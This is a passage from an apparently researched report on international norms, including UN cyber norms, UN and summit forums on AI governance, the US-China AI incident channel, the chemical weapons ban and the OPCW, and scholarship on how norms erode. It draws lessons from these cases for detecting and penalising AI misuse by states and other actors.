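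Intrusions then seemed to fall. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had dropped from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But much of the drop came before the accord. It began in mid-2014, shortly after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and while Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who did private business. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the accord.

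By late 2018 American officials were saying publicly that China had broken its promise. In December the United States charged two men with stealing business secrets for China's Ministry of State Security, and Britain said the campaign breached commitments China had made to it and to the G20. Some analysts think the theft fell less than it appeared to in the figures, because the work moved from military units that were easy to detect to more careful civilian ones. Others think China did hold back, but had less reason to once it was in a trade war with the United States.

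Both accounts may be partly right. The accord probably reinforced a decline already under way, and it is very unlikely to have caused all of it. It had three advantages over the eleven norms: it forbade a specific practice, two leaders made the promise in person, and one of them had sanctions ready. But it also depended on their relationship, and it did not last long after that relationship deteriorated.

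### Are the cyber norms empty?

Critics call the eleven norms empty because they are voluntary, each government judges its own conduct, and the attacks have continued. At the July session, the Dominican Republic's delegate warned that the norms would remain "words on a page" without help for weaker countries, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

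Defenders reply that the norms give states a shared basis for complaint. When the White House condemned the attack on Albania, it cited the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. Iran could deny responsibility, but it could hardly call the standard an American invention, since all UN members had endorsed it the year before. The norm on territory has had a similar use. In June 2021, after a gang thought to be based in Russia shut down a major American fuel pipeline, President Biden asked President Putin to act against such groups. Russia arrested members of another gang the following January. The complaint had some effect for roughly as long as Russia wanted something from the United States, and the cooperation collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine.

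The defenders have the better argument about whether a norm exists. Governments deny attacks that they might have tried to justify, and other governments use the norm's language when they object. This behavior is consistent with a weak norm against damaging civilian infrastructure in peacetime. But the critics are right about compliance, because a basis for complaint restrains a government only if complaints have consequences, and so far these have mostly been minor. For AI, this suggests that fifteen years of talks might produce a text that makes accusations easier, but the penalties would have to come from elsewhere.

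### The UN's new forum for AI

AI gets plenty of attention at the UN, but countries disagree about what to do about it. The Center on International Cooperation cites a UN count in which 128 of 194 speeches in September 2026 mentioned AI. That count includes every mention, whether the speaker was demanding a ban, asking for cheaper computing power or warning against regulation. In the same week, the American and Chinese representatives took opposing positions on global governance at the Security Council. The cyber talks followed a similar pattern. Nearly everyone agreed by 2013 that hacking was a security problem, but diplomats still disagreed about the remedy in 2017.

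The main forum for turning this attention into agreement is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares their statements and finds that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The statements also contained little about where governments should deal with threats to peace and security. Access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

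This strengthens the case for pairing any prohibition with offers of access or training. Its sponsors might also begin with harm to children. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs highlighted this recurring concern in their summary.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 with a harder task. Its new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek governments' agreement on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the result will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027. The Dialogue can give a norm wide legitimacy, including among the 118 countries that, by the UN's assessment, take little part in the main international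 discussions. But it can't force a developer to do anything, and any common understanding will have to satisfy governments that want very different things.

A 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supports the Dialogue and must present its findings at every meeting. It issued a preliminary report in July 2026 and has begun to publish shorter briefs. The cyber talks never had such a body, so governments relied on intelligence agencies and security companies, whose findings rivals could easily reject. A panel with members from many countries is harder to dismiss, but it only advises and cannot make a company hand over data about its models.

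Agreeing on facts also won't settle what the words in a rule mean. In a Geneva session recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys described trying to use AI to match one set of AI rules with another. Both used the word "transparency", but in an international technical standard it meant that a model's output should be explainable, while in the EU's law it meant keeping logs and other evidence. A company could therefore meet one requirement without meeting the other. The session's Costa Rican co-chair told delegates that the world has enough AI principles and should find a common way to prove that people are implementing them.

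### Summits and like-minded coalitions

Britain began a separate series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summits brought together government leaders and heads of AI companies, and the United States and China signed the same declaration at the first one. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced the most concrete results. Governments agreed to connect their national AI safety institutes, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks.

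The summits have since lost focus, partly because each host chooses the theme. In Paris in 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. In New Delhi in 2026, India concentrated on development. The United States signed that declaration, but DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) calls it very general and notes that the United States avoided specific commitments. Geneva will host in 2027 and Abu Dhabi in 2028. Summits are useful for announcing what governments and companies have already worked out, but they have no permanent staff to check a year later whether it was done.

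Coalitions of like-minded states can write stricter rules because governments that disagree can stay out. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, negotiated the first international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. Voluntary schemes are weaker. DENIC notes that some important developers don't feel obliged to report under the G7's Hiroshima process. Coalitions also have trouble recruiting outsiders. The OECD's AI partnership has 47 members, including India and Brazil, yet many African governments see it as a Western project.

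China has proposed an alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organisation headquartered in Shanghai. By mid-2026 its membership rules and mandate were still unclear. Competing forums let a government choose the least demanding one. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that there are many international frameworks for AI but that only a few states take part continuously in the main ones. He also argues that governments still make the decisive choices, even in forums that include companies and campaigners. A new coalition would therefore do better to recruit a few governments able to apply its rule at home than to collect a long list of partners.

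### The US-China incident channel

The smallest forum is the dialogue between the governments of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for advanced AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold it at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two countries would also set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. After their next summit, in Washington in September, the two sides announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and said the next round of the dialogue would be in November.

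ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither text defines an incident. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the November talks to cover how to test models before release and keep human judgment in command. The talks were still pending on 17 November, the day before a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi were to meet again. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

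The channel could be very useful in a crisis. If an AI agent built in one country broke into the other's power grid, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating it as an attack. But the channel only helps if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular talks would help officials learn whom to call and what the other side means by a serious incident. The first such dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little because the two sides had different aims. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted an end to export controls.

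The channel doesn't prohibit anything, and other countries can't see whether the two governments use it honestly. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September exchanges on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt them, just as the trade war after 2018 seems to have weakened the cyber accord. However, that accord spread from two countries to the whole G20 in under two months. If Washington and Beijing agreed on what to report and how soon, other governments could copy their definition.

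### Do too many declarations weaken norms?

Every forum described here can issue another declaration, but the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that this does harm. Declarations are a form of soft law, agreed texts that are not legally binding. When governments keep calling AI urgent and their agreements historic, and nothing follows, companies and officials learn that they can ignore the next text. Unlike the boy's false alarms in the fable, these warnings are true, but people have stopped expecting anyone to act on them. The public may also assume that someone is in charge, which reduces the pressure for real regulation.

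Floridi does not object to soft law in general. "Iterative" soft law prepares the way for binding rules, as decades of voluntary guidelines did for the EU's data protection law. "Substitutive" soft law takes the place of binding rules. To tell them apart while negotiators are still drafting, he looks for four features:

- an expiry date or a review
- a timetable for a binding agreement
- duties for named actors
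- some form of monitoring or reporting

He thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, and he includes the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi declarations and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The OECD's 2019 AI principles are arguably the only exception, because the OECD already had a system in which members review one another.

Floridi says his argument would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely, and there is some evidence that they have. DENIC credits the OECD principles with a key role in both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty. The promise companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks reappeared in 2025 in the EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Nonbinding rules have also become binding beyond Europe. In 1989 two UN agencies set up a voluntary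 scheme under which countries could refuse imports of dangerous pesticides and chemicals, and governments turned it into a binding convention in 1998. That scheme covered a short list of substances, which supports Floridi's point that this change is easier in a well-defined field.

His account of the damage is less well supported. He infers the loss of credibility from research on false alarms and the history of corporate self-regulation, and does not measure it for AI declarations. The great powers' reluctance to be bound could explain both the large number of declarations and the lack of a treaty. If so, fewer declarations would not produce more law. He accepts that institutional design can only partly solve a problem caused by rival interests, and thinks narrow agreements on catastrophic risks are more feasible than a general framework.

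The four features are still a good test for negotiators to apply before they sign. The eleven cyber norms had hardly any of them in 2015. They now have a standing body and a review conference every five years, but no timetable for a treaty. The "common understandings" due in May 2027 could start with more of the features than the cyber norms did if they named who must report an AI incident, to whom and within how many days, and set a date for checking whether anyone had done so.

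## Detecting violations and making them costly: chemical weapons

Governments can use the UN cyber norms to complain about an attack, but no inspectors check whether they comply. The ban on chemical weapons has inspectors, laboratories and a procedure for punishing members. Several governments have violated it since 2013, so its record shows how much such a system can achieve and where it fails.

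### How the ban formed

In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches. Germany argued that it had kept its promise, since a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain and France responded by using gas too, and both sides were soon firing gas shells as well. Gas injured about a million people in the First World War and killed perhaps 90,000.

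The next ban came about partly by accident. At a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the United States proposed to forbid exports of poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them defenceless against countries that had one, so the delegates agreed instead to forbid the use of gas in war. The resulting Geneva Protocol still let governments make and store gas, and it had no inspectors. Italy had joined the protocol but dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians from 1935. The League of Nations had already imposed weak sanctions over Italy's invasion, and it lifted them once Italy had won. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China.

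### Why the main powers held back in the Second World War

Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, but it and its main enemies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. The simplest explanation is deterrence. Germany had thousands of tonnes of the nerve agent tabun. The Allies had no nerve agents, but Hitler's advisers believed they did, and Allied bombers could reach German cities. Deterrence also explains why Italy and Japan used gas, since their victims could not retaliate with it.

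Another explanation is that gas was not very useful. Soldiers had masks, the wind could change, and an army that contaminated the ground then had to advance across it. In July 1944 Churchill asked British planners to consider drenching German cities with gas and told them to leave morality aside. They advised against it because gas would not be decisive and Germany would retaliate.

Richard Price objects that these explanations don't show why leaders held back from using gas in particular. Britain and Germany could also retaliate for air raids, yet each bombed the other's cities. Price argues that earlier bans had set gas apart and made using it first a grave political step, and that armies that expected never to take that step had prepared poorly. The best evidence for this view comes from the Pacific war. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate with gas, yet when American planners proposed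 gassing the garrison of Iwo Jima, their superiors refused. Nearly 7,000 Americans later died there. The Allies' wish not to give Germany an excuse to use gas in Europe could explain that refusal, but it doesn't explain why the United States still did not use gas between Germany's surrender in May and Japan's in August.

Deterrence was probably the main reason Germany and the Allies did not use chemical weapons against each other in the Second World War. But a threat to retaliate works better when both sides know which act will trigger it, and the ban had already identified that act. The norm has been much less effective at protecting people who could not retaliate.

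### Iraq pays almost nothing

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in the early 1980s and later added nerve agents. UN experts quickly confirmed the attacks, in March 1984. The Security Council took two more years to name Iraq in a statement, and it imposed no sanctions. The United States gave Iraq intelligence even though it knew about the chemical attacks, because it did not want Iran to win. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed up to 5,000 people. A Security Council resolution that August condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war but did not name Iraq.

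Iran responded by starting its own chemical weapons programme, which it admitted after the war. Many governments concluded that a ban on use was too weak, and in 1992 negotiators finished a treaty that banned the weapons altogether.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few countries outside it. Members may not develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds an amount that fits that purpose. The ban therefore also covers newly invented poisons.

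The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its system has seven main steps.

1. Each member declares its weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals.
2. Inspectors watch the destruction of declared weapons and visit civilian plants to compare what they find with the declarations. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes of chemicals in all.
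3. A member that suspects another can ask it for an explanation, directly or through the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. Members have done this several times, including over Russia's conduct in Ukraine.
4. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the Council within 12 hours can stop it. No member has ever demanded one. Governments may fear finding nothing, facing a demand in return, or revealing how their spies knew where to look.
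5. Experts establish whether someone used a chemical weapon. They interview witnesses, collect samples and send them to at least two laboratories. The OPCW has done this repeatedly in Syria, and has analysed samples for Britain, Germany and Ukraine.
6. Investigators identify who was responsible. The OPCW has a standing mandate to do this only for Syria.
7. Members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures such as sanctions, or refer a grave case to the UN. They have suspended one country, Syria.

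### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the Convention. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), Syria agreed to join and hand over its stockpile under American and Russian pressure, to avert air strikes. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and that the declared chemicals shipped abroad in 2014 were destroyed. Losing that stockpile was probably the most serious penalty President Bashar al-Assad faced for using gas, and imposing it required a threat of force from outside the treaty.

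The attacks continued, often with chlorine, which any country is allowed to own for treating water. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted more than 300 chemical attacks during the war. It blamed about 98 percent of them on the government and found that around nine in ten came after the Ghouta attack.

The OPCW's fact-finding mission, set up in 2014, could determine whether a chemical attack had taken place but not who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council therefore created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify the perpetrators. It blamed the Syrian government for four attacks, including one with sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for two. Russia, Assad's ally, then vetoed the investigation's renewal, and it ended in November 2017.

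No country has a veto at the OPCW, and in June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to create an Investigation and Identification Team. The team needs only "reasonable grounds" for its conclusions, a lower standard than a criminal court's. Syria refused to let it in until after Assad fell. The team has blamed the Syrian government for six of the seven incidents it has reported on, and Islamic State for the other. Its fifth report came out in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack for which it assigned blame. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) summarises the report's finding that a government helicopter dropped at least one cylinder onto caves at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

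The team's first report, in April 2020, led to the only use of the treaty's penalties so far. The Council gave Syria ninety days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in 2017, Fadel Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Syria declared neither. In April 2021 members suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the OPCW. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer, and Newsday reports that no member had received such a sanction before.

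The suspension did Assad little harm, because his government was already isolated and fighting for survival. The United States had already imposed a harsher penalty by bombing Syrian targets after Khan Shaykhun, and it bombed Syria again, with Britain and France, after a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. The first strikes didn't prevent the Douma attack. Large sarin attacks seem to have stopped after 2017, but by then the government was also winning the war.

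### What inspectors found after Assad

From 2014 the inspectors reported that Syria's declaration was incomplete and identified 26 unresolved issues. They could not prove what Syria was hiding until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government opened suspected sites. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Libby Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The inspectors also found hexamine, a stabiliser that SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, calls a technical signature linking government forces to Ghouta and a later attack. Syria has detained 18 suspects, including major generals.

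Evidence can be lost even when the authorities cooperate. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders. They had asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but found them gone. Officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard.

Russia still disputes the evidence. According to a United Nations summary of a Security Council meeting, Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame and said the organization had compromised itself long ago.

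Members restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The previous November, they had changed the condition to require only progress. This leniency was reasonable because the new government had shown inspectors what the old one hid, but a future violator may ask for the same treatment. By August, inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the hidden bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Over 100 more locations may be connected to the programme, and Gregory Koblentz warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

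No government is known to have copied Assad's mass chemical attacks on towns. Islamic State used mustard agent and chlorine, but it already faced about as many penalties as anyone could impose. The United States concluded in 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in the country's civil war. The OPCW has not investigated, because its staff cannot act there on their own initiative and no member has made a request backed by enough evidence.

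### Russia's poisonings and the tear gas in Ukraine

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. A British woman later died after handling the discarded Novichok bottle. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, and more than twenty countries expelled over 150 Russian diplomats. Ambassador Chris Rampling noted in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that a British inquiry has since held Russia responsible for the woman's death. In 2019 members added Novichok agents to the treaty's most tightly controlled list.

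The expulsions do not seem to have stopped the poisonings. In 2020 German laboratories found Novichok in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW confirmed the finding. He survived but died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said samples from his body showed he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. Russia denies responsibility for all these cases.

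The violations in Ukraine are far more numerous but less deadly. Russian drones drop grenades of CS, a tear gas, which force soldiers from their trenches into the open, where other weapons can kill them. Police may use CS on crowds, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW visited the country and issued three reports between November 2024 and June 2025. Each time, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), two laboratories separately found CS in grenade and soil samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected along the front.

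That proved what the chemical was, but not who had used it. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* explains that the mandate for these visits excluded asking where the grenades came from. Ukraine then ran its own investigation with OPCW technical help, which the Ukrainian news site h.ua says no country had requested before. The resulting report, published in November 2026, attributes a drone attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024 to Russian troops. Taisiia Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026) reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards. This makes the evidence harder to dismiss, but the OPCW has not said who was responsible.

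Russia's envoy called the evidence fabricated. In September, according to the state television site Vesti, he had complained to Russian media that the OPCW had never named who was responsible. Russia had voted in 2018 against giving the OPCW a team to identify perpetrators.

The United States and Britain also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and have imposed sanctions on Russian military units and research centres. The public evidence of chloropicrin use is weaker, because OPCW laboratories have reported finding only CS.

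So far the consequences for Russia have been mostly diplomatic. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports that officials from 34 countries and the EU urged Russia to stop. On 24 November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, with only 46 votes according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Ukraine's count of attacks rose from over 11,000 in November 2025 to over 14,000 a year later. These are one side's figures, but nothing suggests that the criticism has changed what Russian troops do.

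It is also unclear whether Ukraine has copied them. The OPCW's head said in March 2026 that allegations against both sides were growing, but no OPCW laboratory has confirmed Ukrainian use. In July 2025, Russia asked the OPCW for its own technical visit, and the two were still discussing the terms eight months later.

### What carries over to AI

The Convention has worked best against weapons with no peaceful use, such as sarin bombs, which inspectors can count and watch being destroyed. It has worked worst against chlorine and tear gas, which governments may lawfully own. Members must declare which tear gases they hold but need not accept regular inspections. Most AI models are more like chlorine than sarin, since the model that writes a company's advertisements can also write posts for a thousand fake citizens. Finding the model on someone's computer would prove little, so an investigator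 would have to show what that person did with it.

A soil sample can prove that someone released the tear gas CS, because CS doesn't occur in nature. No test for AI-written text is as reliable. Detection software makes mistakes, and people can edit the text or remove a hidden mark from an AI-generated image. Even a perfect test would not be enough to prove a violation, because using AI to write a political message is usually lawful. Investigators would also need evidence of deception, such as one operator controlling hundreds of accounts under different names.

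The best evidence of AI misuse is often the AI company's logs, which can record the user's instructions, payment details and working hours. But the company may be the only source of this evidence, and it has reasons to blame a foreign government or hide its own failures. Chemical weapons investigators reduce this problem by sending samples to two laboratories that analyze them independently. An AI norm could require companies to let two outside teams examine the same logs under rules that protect other users' privacy. This would not help when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because no company keeps a log.

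Chemical weapons investigators also document who has held each sample, so that an accused government can't easily claim that someone tampered with it. The digital equivalent is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. A hash recorded straight after an incident would show that nobody had edited a log since then. Someone could have falsified the log before that, so matching records from the victim, the hosting company and the developer would help.

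It is also harder to identify who is behind a harmful use of AI. In Syria only the government and its allies flew helicopters, so a cylinder dropped from one left few suspects. But thousands of groups can run a network of fake accounts, often through contractors, stolen identities or servers in another country. They can also leave false clues, such as instructions in a language other than their own. An accusation is stronger when it rests on several kinds of evidence that would be hard to fake together, such as the chemistry, munitions and flight data in the Syrian findings.

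Destruction is the part of chemical weapons control that carries over least to AI. Once inspectors have watched a bomb burn, it is gone, but a developer that deletes a model's weights in front of them may have a copy elsewhere. The large data centres that train and run advanced models are the closest equivalent to a declared weapons stockpile, because their expense and electricity use make them harder to hide. Inspectors could count their chips and compare records of what ran on them. That could help enforce a rule on frontier developers, but it would reveal almost nothing about a small team misusing a model that is already public.

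The way governments organised the chemical investigations is easier to copy. A body that investigates AI incidents should already have the power to name culprits when the first serious case occurs, because the accused and its allies will resist granting it afterwards. The body should not depend on the Security Council, and its staff should be able to open an inquiry without a government's request. It would also have to work faster than the chemical investigators. The new Syrian authorities could still hand over boxes of old documents in 2026, but companies may delete their logs within weeks, so a norm would need to specify how long companies must keep logs.

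Penalties also need to be planned in advance. Iraq faced almost no penalties in the 1980s despite quick and convincing proof that it had used chemical weapons, and the OPCW's sanction on Syria came four years after the attacks that prompted it. Some AI violators will be easier to punish, because a developer can close an account within hours and a regulator can fine a company. To punish a powerful government, supporters of an AI norm would have to agree beforehand which sanctions would follow a finding of a violation, and accept that they might have to impose them without the UN.

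## How defection spreads and how it can be contained

Defection means breaking, leaving or openly disregarding a norm one had accepted. A norm can survive a violator that nobody copies, as the ban on chemical weapons survived Assad's use of them. Defection is more dangerous when others imitate or come to accept it. The table lists the main forms of defection. It also includes silence by onlookers, which often determines whether defection spreads.

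| Form | Example | What it usually signals |
|---|---|---|
| Secret violation | In 2025 someone apparently laid new mines near the border between Thailand and Cambodia, which both belong to the landmine treaty | The violator expects condemnation, so the norm still has some force |
| Reinterpretation | American government lawyers redefined torture after 2001 | The government wants to engage in the conduct without the stigma |
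| Open rejection | Japan argues that hunting plentiful whale species is legitimate | The government denies the obligation and would like others to drop it too |
| Formal exit | Five European countries left the landmine treaty | The government thinks it may need the forbidden conduct, but would rather leave than cheat |
| Silence by others | In 1988 the UN Security Council condemned chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war without naming Iraq | Unclear, since onlookers may approve, lack information or have interests of their own |

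Practice can also change without governments acknowledging it. Petersohn's *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force* studies the trade in hired combat services, which has grown since 2013 even though governments never revised the norm against mercenaries. Petersohn argues that after a violation, all sides gain from keeping up a "compliance façade". Anyone who read only official statements would therefore think the norm was intact.

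### Disputes over application and validity

Governments constantly argue about norms, and many of these arguments don't weaken them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. In a dispute over application, both sides accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, someone denies that the obligation is right at all. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect arguments about application to make a norm more precise and arguments about validity to weaken it over time. But even arguments about application can weaken a norm if they never end, because people no longer know what counts as a violation.

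Their example of a dispute over application is the responsibility to protect. Governments disagreed about whether the 2011 intervention in Libya had gone beyond protecting civilians to overthrowing the regime, but few denied that states have a duty to protect their people. This is a generous view of the doctrine's strength, because the Security Council never authorised a similar intervention in Syria, and the duty protects few people if governments endorse it but seldom act on it.

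Whaling is their example of a dispute that moved on to whether the norm itself was valid. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Campaigners had secured the necessary three-quarters majority partly by encouraging countries without whaling fleets to join. The United States then threatened trade and fishing sanctions against countries that kept hunting, and commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade. But Norway resumed it in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and did the same.

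The way campaigners won that vote may have contributed to the later defections. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) compares six norms and finds that they tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims. In the four modern cases, which include whaling, whether challengers moved from disputing how a norm applied to disputing the norm itself depended on how fair they thought the institution's procedures were. In the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, it depended more on the challengers' relative power.

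African objections to the duty to prosecute international crimes became more radical and grew into a challenge to international criminal justice as a whole, while American objections to the torture ban did not spread in this way. *Contestation from Within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) attributes much of the difference to hierarchy, since the bodies that oversee the torture ban give governments less cause for frustration. *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch, 2017) notes that attacking a norm's validity can also backfire, because it may provoke other governments into defending a norm they had taken for granted.

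The distinction is hard to draw in practice because a government that wants to escape a norm has good reason to present its objection as a narrow point about how the norm applies.

### Torture after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, United States government lawyers argued that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan. They also defined torture narrowly enough to allow the interrogation methods the government wanted, and claimed that the president could override the law in any case. Meanwhile, officials insisted that the United States did not torture anyone.

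The torture norm allows no exceptions, so a government that claims one is attacking the norm itself. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, call this "covert validity contestation". One way to recognise such a claim is to ask what would remain forbidden if every government made it. Very little torture would remain forbidden if any leader could set the ban aside in an emergency.

Ryder McKeown argued in *Norm Regress* (2009) that American policy was slowly destroying the norm against torture, and that any public challenge weakens a norm, even if its defenders win. Schmidt and Sikkink looked for this damage in other countries and found mixed evidence. No state withdrew from the torture treaties, and more than forty joined the UN convention after 2000. Ten of the new members refused to recognise the authority of its oversight committee, a higher share than before. But while few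 governments had objected to reservations of this kind before 2000, 26 did so afterwards.

Leaked American diplomatic cables show that officials from European allies complained in private for years with little effect. Some of their governments then limited their cooperation. Dutch worries that prisoners would end up at Guantanamo Bay helped delay a deployment to Afghanistan by almost two and a half years. Britain began requiring a request for every American intelligence flight through its airports.

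Other governments borrowed American excuses for mistreating detainees. Sudan adopted the idea of "illegal combatants", and officials in Comoros described their treatment of detainees in 2014 as "enhanced interrogation techniques". China, Iran and Cuba used the scandal to argue that the United States had no standing to criticise them, but no government announced that torture was now acceptable.

Schmidt and Sikkink also compared scores for how much each government tortured, which researchers had compiled from Amnesty International and US State Department reports. The world average was roughly flat after 2000. But forty governments had actively helped the CIA, for example by hosting a secret prison or seizing suspects, and their scores worsened relative to those of other countries. The two groups' scores had not differed significantly before 2001.

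Defection from the norm against torture seems to have spread more through collaboration with the CIA than through example. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the governments that helped the CIA may also have faced more terrorism, which could have led them to torture more anyway. The damage was worst in countries without strong domestic legal institutions, so anyone who wants an international norm to survive a powerful defector has good reason to get it into national law first.

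### Do norms die?

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) disagree with McKeown's diagnosis. They re-examine four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the requirement that states formally declare war. They conclude that norms become obsolete, change or are replaced, but seldom vanish. Norms can survive a great deal of non-compliance because each belongs to a larger structure of rules, as the torture ban belongs to human rights law.

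Panke and Petersohn (2016) argue in *Norm challenges and norm death* that norms sometimes die, and try to explain which ones. The challengers must first be stronger than the norm's defenders. The outcome then depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its environment is. A precise norm dies when circumstances change, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit them. A vague norm in stable circumstances survives but covers less than before. Their 2012 article, as summarised by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, traced the decline of norms to unpunished violations. On that account, a norm has disappeared once people stop describing the new practice as a violation.

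Scholars on both sides discuss the 1936 rule on submarines, and each side can find some support in what happened to it. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal treated the rule as still law and found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had breached it. But the tribunal did not base his sentence on those breaches, because the British and American navies had also sunk ships without warning.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "die", which Percy and Sandholtz reserve for a norm that no longer exists in any form. The rule's survival did little to protect merchant crews in 1942. But survival can matter later, because reviving a norm is probably easier than building one from nothing.

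Panke and Petersohn's argument also complicates the usual advice to word a ban precisely. If they are right, a precise AI rule is at greater risk than a vague one because AI changes quickly. They support the argument with only six illustrative cases, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. Regular reviews that let members update the definitions without reopening the prohibition itself would reduce that risk.

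### The landmine withdrawals

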